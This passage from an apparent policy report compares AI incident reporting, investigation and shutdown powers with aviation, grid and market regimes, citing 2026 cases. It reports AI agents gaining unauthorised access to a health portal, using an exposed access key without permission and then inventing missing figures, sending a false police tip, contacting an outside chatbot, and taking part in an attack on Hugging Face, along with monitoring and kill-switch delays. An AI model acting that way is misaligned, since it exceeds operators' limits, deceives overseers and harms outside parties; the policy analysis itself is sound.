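| Grid standards | Within an hour for the worst events | By bodies that also set penalties | Relays and operators | Under a second to minutes | Numerical thresholds |
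| Aircraft accidents | Immediate | Yes, by a separate body | The regulator | A day or more to ground a fleet | In law |
| AI, December 2026 | In the EU and California, with a vague federal demand | Voluntary | The Commission in the EU, mainly the developer in the US | Hours to stop, often weeks to discover | Several competing ones |

### One incident under several definitions

The October guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that this differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system causes the incident rather than being its target. Such actions count even if they harm nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into them. The guidance defines a near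 miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident.

The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits this definition but falls outside others. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state law, roughly, counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in Congress excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in such a test, with an unreleased model, although the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

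Market and grid rules avoid much of this confusion by using numerical thresholds. A grid operator must report an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts that lasts 15 minutes, whatever the cause. AI has no obvious equivalent of a megawatt, so the definition of an AI incident will probably have to depend on which boundary the agent crossed. A very flexible definition may be hard to apply. The emergency response teams agreed on a format that could describe almost anything and then found it hard to use.

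### Reporting and investigation

A duty to report helps only if the company knows what happened. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was looking for figures on public drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days. A five-day deadline that began with the discovery would have removed most of the 30-day delay but would not have helped OpenAI find the incident sooner.

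Anthropic took longer to discover its incident but reported it sooner after that. According to Hoefer, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Companies therefore need a duty to search their own logs as well as to report what they find.

In the Hugging Face case, a trusted exchange like CERT could have asked all the large developers to check their systems. This might have considerably shortened the nine days OpenAI took to link the attack to its own agents. The exchange would have needed companies willing to answer honestly, but no legal powers.

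Aviation offers the most attractive model for investigating AI incidents, but also the hardest to copy. The outside inquiry at OpenAI was voluntary and brief. GovAI thinks such limited inquiries left important questions unanswered, and recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, with rules on which data developers must keep. The EU's regime does not require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

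Crash investigators usually have wreckage, a flight recorder and a documented design. An AI investigator would be working from many transcripts and a model whose behaviour its developer cannot fully explain, and so might find out how an agent escaped without learning why it tried.

The other difficulty is getting companies to report candidly. Hoefer notes that a good incident report sets out what failed and when engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. In November, according to Shorouk News, members of the White House task force asked agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, a month after the task force had threatened consequences. GovAI suggests a trial of similar protections. Such protections can work, as they have in aviation, but those in aviation are narrow. The FAA's waiver does not cover deliberate violations, and under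 the NTSB's rule victims can still sue using other evidence.

Some companies already report AI misbehaviour without being legally required to. OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the first six cases, including a model that used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it could not find. These reports are useful, but because they are voluntary, companies can leave cases out.

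### Halting in time

OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 gives some idea of how fast an AI developer can stop its own system. Mediafax reports that monitoring detected an agent's contact with an outside chatbot about 15 minutes after it happened, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. As at Knight Capital, most of the delay came after someone noticed.

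The Kill Switch bill would have companies report within 15 days, after which the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher bar. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against political misuse, but the procedure would be far too slow to stop an agent that is already loose. The powers in both bills suit slower problems, like the one the FAA faced after Lion Air, when a known danger remained in service.

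Shutting down a popular model would also do harm. The Kill Switch bill covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and many businesses depend on those systems. An order to switch one off could disrupt them as the CrowdStrike outage did, so any such power needs a rehearsed plan for customers who lose service.

The market model of automatic limits set in advance fits best for an agent that does damage in minutes. The October practices come close to this because they include policies for shutting down an agent if it breaks its limits or monitoring fails, but they are voluntary. Knight's case suggests that somebody would need to test the stop even under a mandatory rule.

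### New bodies or existing regulators

One argument for relying on existing regulators is that AI agents act in places that already have rules. A broker whose trading agent goes wrong is still subject to the market access rule, which limits orders regardless of what produced them, and the FAA would still have to certify an AI system in a cockpit. These agencies already know their industries and have legal powers, whereas new bodies take time to build, as the years spent on CERT's network and the grid standards show. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in October 2026, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as a way to coordinate its existing criminal and civil enforcement. People who expect AI to spread slowly, like Narayanan and Kapoor, have a further reason to prefer existing agencies.

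Supporters of new arrangements can answer that the 2026 incidents mostly fell outside any regulator's jurisdiction. No sector's regulator is responsible for an unreleased model in a developer's test environment, and the agents' victims included a software company, a foreign health portal and a police department. Existing agencies may also lack the skills. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers cannot make up for this, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that his bill would add a new duty to an existing agency, giving the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release.

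Both arguments seem right about different incidents. Existing regulators are probably sufficient when an AI system fails in an industry they already supervise, provided they test its limits and don't just ask for a certificate. The clearest need is for a new investigator of failures inside AI companies or across several industries. It would not need the power to write rules or issue fines, and the NTSB's example suggests it would learn more without it. It would need the legal power to obtain logs and models, which the outside team at OpenAI did not have.

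By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the competing AI bills. One dispute is over whether federal rules should override state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, while a revised version of another bill would replace only the weaker ones. Existing committees also defend their territory, and some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees interest in both parties but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

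Some House members have formed a caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues write that it would use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find the causes and inform Congress. The caucus is closer to the informal network that fought the Morris worm in 1988 than to the institution set up afterward.
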